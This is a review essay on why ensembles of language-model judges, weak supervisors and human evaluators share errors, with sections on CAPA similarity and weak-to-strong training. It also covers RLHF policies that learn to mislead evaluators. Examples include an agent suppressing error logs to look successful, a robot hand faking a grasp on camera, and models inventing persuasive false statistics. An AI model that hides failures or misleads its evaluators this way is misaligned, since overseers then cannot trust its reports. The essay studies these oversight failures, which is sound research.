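No method of counting votes can produce a label that none of the judges chose. Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β for any system that outputs one of the models' answers, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. On MNLI, β is 5.1%, so the limit is 94.9%.

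All nine judges chose the wrong label on only 51 of the panel's 280 errors. On the other 229, at least one judge chose the right label but was outvoted. So adding a judge that can distinguish inputs the others conflate, as Mahran's account requires of a useful overseer, helps only if its vote changes the result. To correct the 229 errors, the system would have to identify which judge to trust on each item, but Kohli's weights for a judge are the same on every item.

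Chen's experiments suggest that it is hard to learn which model to choose for each question. In a pool of 15 models, the best one answered 92.3% of a mixed set of questions correctly, and choosing the right model for each question would have raised this to 96.7%. The best of the four automatic methods Chen tried achieved about 9% of that gain, and the true figure could easily be zero.

Chen also found that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few of those could have faulty answer keys.

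Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often the whole panel fails together. Suppose, for example, that three judges each err half the time, with no correlation between any pair. They are never all wrong if the number of errors on each item is always zero or two, but they are all wrong on a quarter of the items if it is always one or three. Every pair of judges behaves identically in both cases. A developer who wants to know how often a panel fails together should therefore measure this directly on items with known answers.

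### More judges and stronger ones

Adding judges from the same pool of models has not helped much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the three inference datasets that Kohli used and found that they amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

Using more accurate judges may even increase the correlation between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% of the time on the other (349 models). If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

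Those baselines are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people who reason independently. But Kim and colleagues also compared models with each other, which doesn't depend on the baseline. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Similarly, in Kohli's panel, the best judge from each of the seven families together provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven.

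Juries also gain little when the judges are already accurate. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small open models mark answers as correct or incorrect, then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The difference, about 39 of 64,824 verdicts, is well within the margin of error. The worst jury scored 88.82%. The judges shared these errors even though they had the reference answers and didn't have to solve the problems themselves.

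Grading against a rubric gives a similar result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared juries that took the median of their members' scores with their most accurate member, and found that no jury was reliably better on any of seven datasets.

### Ambiguous items and doubtful labels

Some of the disagreement between Kohli's panel and the human labels may not be judge error, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Of the 51 items on which all nine judges were scored wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators.

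Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Five of the 51 items were in the third of items on which people disagreed least, where independent judges would almost never all be wrong.

Kohli's simulation of independent judges also accounted for difficulty by using separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. This adjustment explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels. But human disagreement measures how hard an item is for people, so an item that people find easy and language models find hard would count as easy. Those are the items on which a panel of models has a shared gap.

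The most common human label can also be wrong. If all nine judges gave the right answer to an item with a wrong label, Kohli's method would count nine simultaneous errors and overstate the correlation. Kohli tested only a small part of this problem by reversing all 28 exact ties between labels across the three inference datasets, which changed the number of effective votes by at most 1.3%.

RewardBench is a better test because each pair has a fixed right answer instead of a majority label. The panel had 1.99 effective votes on it. But the fixed answers can still be wrong, and when judges are accurate, even a few wrong answers can greatly raise the measured correlation between judges' errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 5% of the pairs, that correlation would be about 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 that Kohli found.

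But if wrong labels alone explained the correlated errors, voting would remove nearly all of the judges' own errors. In this example, the panel would match the labels 95% of the time, compared with 90.5% for each judge. In Kohli's data, the panel scored 2.8 points below its best member, so the judges must have shared some real mistakes.

Li and colleagues compare the share of judges that chose each label with the share of people who did, rather than treating one label as correct. They ask how many randomly drawn human labels would match the full human distribution as well as the judges' labels do. For 32 judges, the number was between 2.3 and 3.8, depending on the dataset. This is somewhat higher than the number of effective votes, but still far below 32.

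### Panels that beat a single judge

An earlier, widely cited result seems to contradict Kohli's. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli suggests that the paper compared its panel with the average judge, but it compared the panel with GPT-4, which was not a member. The results also allow a comparison with the panel's best member. The table shows agreement with human graders on three question-answering datasets, measured by Cohen's κ.

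| Dataset | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel was about as good as its best member, much as in Kohli's main test. It beat GPT-4 mostly because it had members that were individually better at this task. GPT-4's results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Judges had to check whether an answer contained the reference answer, and Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using too much outside knowledge. When they told it not to overthink, its κ on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

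The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking models. Its rankings correlated at 0.917 with those from a large public vote, compared with 0.883 for its best members. The amount by which the panel over- or underrated different models also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Voting can cancel such biases, including a judge's leniency towards its own answers, because they differ from judge to judge.

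A panel of judges can have few effective votes and still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. These combinations provided about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. The number of effective votes describes how much the judges' errors overlap. Whether the panel beats its best judge also depends on how much better that judge is than the others.

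Choosing a panel's judges carefully can help more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. They found replacements that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more varied. They removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. However, they chose and scored the panels on the same labelled items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

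When a panel of language-model judges accepts a factual claim but its members tend to miss the same errors, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking the claim against evidence instead of collecting more votes.

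## Supervisors that resemble the models they train

Voting helps less when the judges on a panel share errors. An overseer that shares errors with the policy approves the policy's mistakes or trains the policy to repeat them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges score similar models higher, that models learn more from supervisors that differ from them, and that models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

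### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and err independently. They agree on 81.3%, because both are right on 81% and both pick the same wrong option on another 0.3%. Two independent models that are right half the time agree on only 33.3%.

Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this. If a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies and each question has k options, then

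expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose the accurate pair agrees on 85% of questions and the weaker pair on 60%. Their CAPA values are 0.20 and 0.40, so the weaker pair is more similar although it agrees less often.

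Unlike the error correlation used in earlier sections, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to all the options. Observed agreement is the probability that two answers, one drawn from each model's probabilities, match, averaged over the questions. The average probability assigned to the right option replaces accuracy.

CAPA can still misstate how similar two models are. Two identical models that give each of four options a probability of 25% have a CAPA of 0, so models that spread probability across the options score as less similar than models that concentrate it on one. The formula also ignores differences in difficulty between questions. If two models both answer the easy half of a test correctly and guess independently on the rest, their CAPA is 0.33, even though they share no misconception.

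### Judges and the models they resemble

To test judges, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark covering 14 subjects. Each model answered the questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

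All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

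Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors could produce the same result without any preference. Suppose a judge uses commit-first judging and so accepts only answers that match its own. Its score for a model is then the rate at which the two agree, and among equally accurate models, that rate is highest for those with the highest CAPA.

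Kim and colleagues graded models on leaderboard data, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Some of the effect may be a real preference among judges for their own outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports that Pombal and colleagues found that this bias persisted when judges graded against objective criteria, and that using several judges reduced it but did not remove it.

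### Learning from a weaker model

In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model, the supervisor, trains on correct labels for a task. It then labels new examples, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues explain this as *elicitation*, meaning the labels draw out knowledge the student already has.

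Goel and colleagues repeated the procedure with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks with two possible answers. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and the supervisors averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students averaged 82.5%. Training on correct labels would have brought them to 86.3%.

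Students gained more when their CAPA with the supervisor was lower. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This is only weak evidence that a developer should look for a supervisor less similar to the student. All the student-supervisor pairs were about equally similar on any one task, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks, which can differ in many other ways.

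In a second, more direct analysis, the researchers sorted examples by whether the supervisor got them right and whether the student got them right when trained on correct labels. The table shows how often the student was right in each group when trained on the supervisor's labels instead.

| Supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
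|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 99% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 56% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 59% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% | 12% |

The second row supports elicitation, since the student often gets the answer right where its supervisor gets it wrong. The third row suggests that the supervisor also passes on knowledge that correct labels did not bring out. But when both were wrong, the student stayed wrong 88% of the time, and the remaining 12% could be chance, since retraining on a different random half of the correct labels changed about as many answers. Some of these examples may just be too difficult for both models, so the last row isn't a pure measure of shared gaps.

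### Random and systematic label errors

As with rewards, random errors in labels do much less harm than systematic ones. Suppose two supervisors label product reviews as positive or negative, and each is right 80% of the time. One makes mistakes at random. The other misreads every review that contains a negation, such as "not bad", and these make up 20% of the reviews.

With enough examples, a student of the first supervisor is trained on the right label for about 80% of reviews of every kind. It minimises its training loss by giving the right label a probability of 0.8 for every review, so if it then picks the more likely label, it is always right. A student of the second supervisor can lower its loss by learning to misread negation, so it ends up 80% accurate like its supervisor. The first student has an advantage only if it learns general rules, because a student that memorised each label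 would copy the random mistakes too.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a student that fits a fixed set of features and minimises squared error. Divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, of size E_in, and a part it can't, of size E_out. Then

supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = E_in + A

where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student beats its supervisor if E_out is greater than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how well its student will do.

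The proof doesn't cover the usual training of language models, which also changes the features. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a nonlinear model in which the student learns the task's easy features from the teacher but relies on its own earlier training for harder features that the teacher can't capture.

If the student starts with the same mistake as the supervisor, training on the supervisor's labels can reinforce it. Suppose the student gives the right label a probability of 0.1 on reviews with a negation. Training moves this probability toward the share of such reviews that the supervisor labels correctly. With the first supervisor, it rises toward 0.8, which corrects the student's answers. With the second, it falls toward zero, so the student becomes more confident in the mistake while its training loss goes down. The student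 can still improve if something it learns from other examples carries over to negation.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) replaces the labels with criticism. A weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. These comments improved strong models' performance on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, but only good comments helped reliably, so the training method filters out poor ones. The critic doesn't have to solve the task, but it does have to find flaws in the answer, and it would probably miss those caused by a misconception it shares with the stronger model.

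### Whether mistakes are becoming more alike

For their third result, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on two benchmarks, both overall and in individual subjects. The trend was similar when they used only each model's top answer, so it isn't just a result of better models being more decisive.

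Those models date from 2025 at the latest. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports how often newer models misclassify the same financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, and 27 of their errors were on the same passages. If their errors were independent, they would share two or three. The figures imply an error correlation of about 0.75, which is very high for models from rival companies. Two open models from different companies, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-12B, made more than twice as many errors and had a correlation of about 0.7. Errors are therefore highly correlated in the newest models, but this comparison gives little sign that the correlation increases with accuracy.

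Two other studies look for a trend over time in models' choices rather than their errors. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in web documents. They measured how much the choices overlapped beyond what the sentences' length and position would explain. This excess was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026, compared with 0.040 for two human readers. They could not separate the effect of release date from that of model size.

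*The One-Word Census* (2026) had the same difficulty. Newer models from six developers tended to give less unusual one-word answers (correlation with release order: −0.27). When the researchers compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. None of these studies repeats Goel and colleagues' test on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether errors are still becoming more alike.

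### Shared data, copied outputs and hard questions

Shared training data is a plausible cause, particularly the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. The base version of Falcon3 had a CAPA of 0.04 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 with Mistral 7B. For the instruction-tuned versions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that CAPA rises because developers tune their models on similar instructions. But tuning can also make a model more decisive, which raises CAPA by itself.

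A version of Falcon3 built on a different architecture, Mamba, resembled the tuned Llama and Mistral models much less, with CAPA values of about 0.06. Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, but it seems to have helped in this small comparison.

Having the same developer explains only a little of the similarity between models. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and other factors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models that estimated quantities, although their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Public text that all developers use could explain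 the similarity across companies, but none of these studies varied the training data to test this.

A model trained on another model's outputs could copy that model's mistakes directly. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two. This suggests a shared origin, but one pair can't show how common such cases are. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but developers may still train on their rivals' outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also mentions shared data and copied outputs as possible causes, but only as an intuition.

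Question difficulty could explain why CAPA rises with accuracy, because better models fail mainly on hard questions. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they doubt this explanation. But they averaged over strong and weak models at each level, so the test does not show that CAPA still rises with accuracy when difficulty is held constant. Some rise would also be unsurprising, because weak models often guess and their guesses seldom match, whereas a stronger model's mistakes are more likely to come from plausible reasoning that other models also follow.

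Faulty questions can make models look more alike than they are. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer marked wrong on six of 198 problems. The paper counted four of the six as real shared errors. On one of the six, the models had given the reference answer in different units. On another, all four models made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

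### Different but less accurate supervisors

A supervisor can differ from the student and still teach it badly. Suppose a student gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Supervisor A gets 10% wrong, all of them questions that the student also gets wrong. Supervisor B gets 30% wrong, independently of the student. The student's CAPA is 0.62 with A and 0 with B. If the student copies every label, its accuracy rises to 90% with A but falls to 70% with B, because B corrects 14 of the student's 20 errors per hundred questions and adds 24 new ones. B is the better supervisor only if the student can filter out most of B's errors, as it could if they were random.

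This happened in Goel and colleagues' experiments. They also tried three smaller supervisors, which were less accurate than the untrained student on some tasks. Training on their labels lowered the student's accuracy on those tasks, and the researchers removed all three from the analysis. The reported benefit of a supervisor that differs from the student therefore applies to supervisors that were accurate enough to help.

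Combining models' answers involves a similar trade-off. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On a hard benchmark, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models could outvote it. Among models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model.

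Tieman and Markou also found a benefit from diversity at equal accuracy. They had 38 models answer the same open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much structure the texts shared. Two texts compress better together when they have more in common. Pairs of models whose texts shared less structure gave the same wrong answers somewhat less often on unrelated benchmarks. In groups of five models chosen for diversity by this measure, the majority answer was wrong on 11.4 questions per hundred, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

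A developer choosing a supervisor can reasonably require enough accuracy first, then prefer one whose errors differ from the student's. This may still not identify the best supervisor. In Li and Cai's analysis, a supervisor with large errors can be the most useful if the student filters those errors out, but weighting supervisors by their own errors would give it almost no weight.

Comparing the supervisors' labels is not enough to choose between them, because the comparison cannot reveal an error they all make. If every supervisor labels "not bad" as negative, their labels are the same as they would be if "not bad" really were negative. Li and Cai prove that a developer needs some correct labels to choose well in general. In their model, the number of correct labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student.

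## Human evaluators and what they cannot see

Developers usually rely on people for correct labels, but people also approve work with errors they can't see. In RLHF, a policy can then learn to produce outputs that look right to its evaluators, whether or not the outputs are right.

### The robot hand

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

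The evaluators lacked the evidence to tell whether the hand was holding the ball or was only in front of it, because the two looked alike from a single camera angle. Anyone could have told them apart from the side. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

If the policy received the exact positions of the hand and the object, it could distinguish a grasp from a near miss, so only the evaluators had the capability gap. The policy shared that gap if it worked from the same flat video as they did. Either way, training would favour the near miss, because the evaluators approved it and it was presumably easier than a grasp.

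### Rewarding what evaluators believe

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in cases where the policy sees everything that happens and the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it trains the policy to maximise the value that evaluators believe the policy has achieved.

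Write V for a policy's true average value and V_obs for the average value that evaluators believe it has. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

V_obs − V = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to evaluators. Switching from the best policy to the selected one raises V_obs and lowers V, so the left side, V_obs − V, grows. E⁺ must therefore rise, E⁻ fall, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for the case where the same events always produce the same observations.

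*Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy looks better by making evaluators overestimate it more. The term does not imply intent to deceive. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy makes evaluators underestimate it less, at the expense of true value. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

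One of their examples shows both effects. An AI agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can stop, try the installation with normal logging, or try it with error messages suppressed. Stopping is worth 1 and a successful installation is worth 11. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5.

The evaluator sees only the log. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped. If the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely, they value such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If the installation succeeds half the time, suppressing errors appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2, or 4.5, but its true value is (11 − 5)/2, or 3.

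The table compares this case with one in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| Agent's choice | True value, 50% success | Believed value | True value, 10% success | Believed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

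In the 50% case, normal logging is actually best, but RLHF selects error suppression, which is deceptive inflation. RLHF would select normal logging only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

In the 10% case, the evaluator is suspicious enough to prevent error suppression, but the suspicion causes overjustification instead. The agent should stop, but stopping looks to the evaluator like a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects an installation attempt that will probably fail, because the evaluator can at least see from its log that the agent hid nothing.

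Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices in both cases, and the resulting policies behaved as predicted. In these examples the evaluator confuses a hidden failure with stopping, but the policy can tell them apart, so the gap is not shared.

### When feedback determines the goal

If a developer knows what evaluators believe, the learning system can attribute their approval to the event they believe they saw. In the robot hand example, the system would treat approval of the near miss as evidence that people value a grasp.

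Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their installation examples, and it produced the truly best policy in three. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average value for the two kinds of success. The evaluator's choices are all consistent with a reward model that overvalues success with errors suppressed and undervalues ordinary success to match. The same ambiguity existed in the 10% case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

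A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, since people rarely imagine every event behind an output. An output's true value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. The evaluator's rating weights the features the same way but uses the strengths the evaluator believes they have. This model also covers evaluators who see the whole output but lack the skill to judge it.

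In one example, an evaluator rates four programs and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Since the evaluator doesn't notice a vulnerability in any of the programs, the ratings contain no information about how much they care about vulnerabilities. A learned goal that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the ratings perfectly.

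A learning system can correct for a vulnerability that the evaluator missed if the evaluator also rates a program with a vulnerability they notice. Suppose the two programs are otherwise alike, and the evaluator rates the first 2 and the second −3. The difference implies that a vulnerability is worth −5, so the first program is really worth −3. The evaluator doesn't have to correct the original mistake, but the system has to know which vulnerability they noticed. If it assumed they noticed both, the two ratings would conflict.

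More generally, feedback determines the goal if the true feature description of every possible output can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature descriptions that evaluators believe. Prior knowledge about the goal can reduce the number of examples needed.

This result is theoretical, and developers have neither a list of the features evaluators care about nor a record of what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained model to supply both. That could work for a vulnerability that the model represents but the evaluators miss, as long as the evaluators notice vulnerabilities in other programs. It would not help with a property that neither the model nor the evaluators can detect.

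### Evaluators with three minutes

Evaluators can also miss errors because they lack time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for evaluators with limited time to catch.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a similar-sized model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

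The question-answering model was trained with two reward models, one that learned from people's judgments of arguments for particular answers and one that learned from public votes on chatbot responses. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because the students mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
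|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

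After RLHF, when the question-answering model defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its incorrect programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test.

Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll casts serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original measurements may still show that people are bad at catching certain wrong answers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

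In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people and that this has happened in practice.

### Exploiting a weakness or sharing it

A policy *exploits* a human weakness if training on people's approval makes it produce more of the errors they miss. It *shares* the weakness if it also can't tell correct answers from errors in those cases. A policy can do both. For example, a model that doesn't know the answer to a question can still learn that people are more likely to approve of an argument with precise statistics.

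The remedy depends on whether the policy can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it can, a better reward or question may bring that ability out; otherwise, the correction has to come from elsewhere. Likewise, a debate between two models doesn't help a human judge with an error that neither model can detect.

The experiments by Wen and colleagues don't settle which of these happened. Training the models on true correctness instead improved their accuracy and made them mislead evaluators much less often, so they had some ability that the original rewards did not bring out. But the researchers also tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own programming model, it did little better than chance. The model may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, or the probe may not have transferred between models.

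A policy can also exploit an evaluator's misconception without sharing it, by agreeing with the evaluator. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can lead to such uncritical agreement, which may reinforce users' misconceptions.

### How closely annotators look

Evidence suggests that annotators' explanations are a poor sign of how carefully they compared two responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choice. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps.

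One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed one saying that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Real annotation software doesn't swap people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. But those choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

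Wu then reversed some of the labels in a preference dataset at random and trained reward models on it. With 10% of the labels reversed, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between the scores of the better and worse responses was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Developers who check only accuracy could easily overlook this damage.

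Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the easiest 30% left most of it intact. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on the hard pairs, so tests with random errors may overstate how well human feedback works.

Language-model judges aren't a simple replacement for human evaluators. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. But some relied on rereading their own explanations. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements when its explanation was visible and 51.7% when it had given only a choice.

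### Cancers that radiologists and AI both miss

To find out whether people and models make the same mistakes, researchers need cases that both have judged and whose right answer is known. Breast cancer screening provides such cases, because a biopsy can later confirm a cancer.

In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that both radiologists had reported as normal. Experts reviewed those earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to further tests. Jiang and colleagues call these "missed" cancers.

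The researchers then tested two AI models, GMIC and GLAM, after further training on Australian images. GMIC detected 83.0% of the missed cancers and 89.5% of the others. GLAM detected 79.8% and 87.3%. Both models therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the cancers that radiologists had missed.

GMIC's errors overlap slightly with the radiologists' earlier misses. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.09, compared with 0.39 for the pairs of language-model judges in Kohli's main test. The true overlap could be larger, because the data include only cancers that screening eventually found and so omit any that both the radiologists and the AI keep missing.

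Jiang and colleagues are probably too optimistic in suggesting that adding AI to two radiologists might catch over 82% of the cancers the radiologists would otherwise miss. The AI, GMIC, also detected about 89% of the cancers that experts couldn't see on the earlier images even when they knew the diagnosis, so it was most likely reading the later images, on which the cancers were easier to see. If so, the study shows that cancers radiologists once missed remain somewhat harder for AI, but it doesn't show how many the AI would have caught at the time.

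The study also compared cancers by how closely two radiologists agreed on their location. GMIC detected 95.5% of the cancers on which they agreed almost perfectly and 90.8% of those on which they agreed poorly, while GLAM detected 93.2% and 87.5%. So lesions that are hard for people to locate are also harder for these models to detect.

A reader can also be right for the wrong reason, by flagging a breast that has cancer but marking the wrong spot. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 human readers. When a correct answer also required finding the lesion, the AI's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5% and the readers' average from 87.5% to 83.2%. These figures don't show whether the AI and the readers made mistakes on the same cases.

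### Auditing a clinician and a model together

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how much a language model's errors overlap with their clinicians' errors before adopting it. Clinicians first record their diagnosis without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

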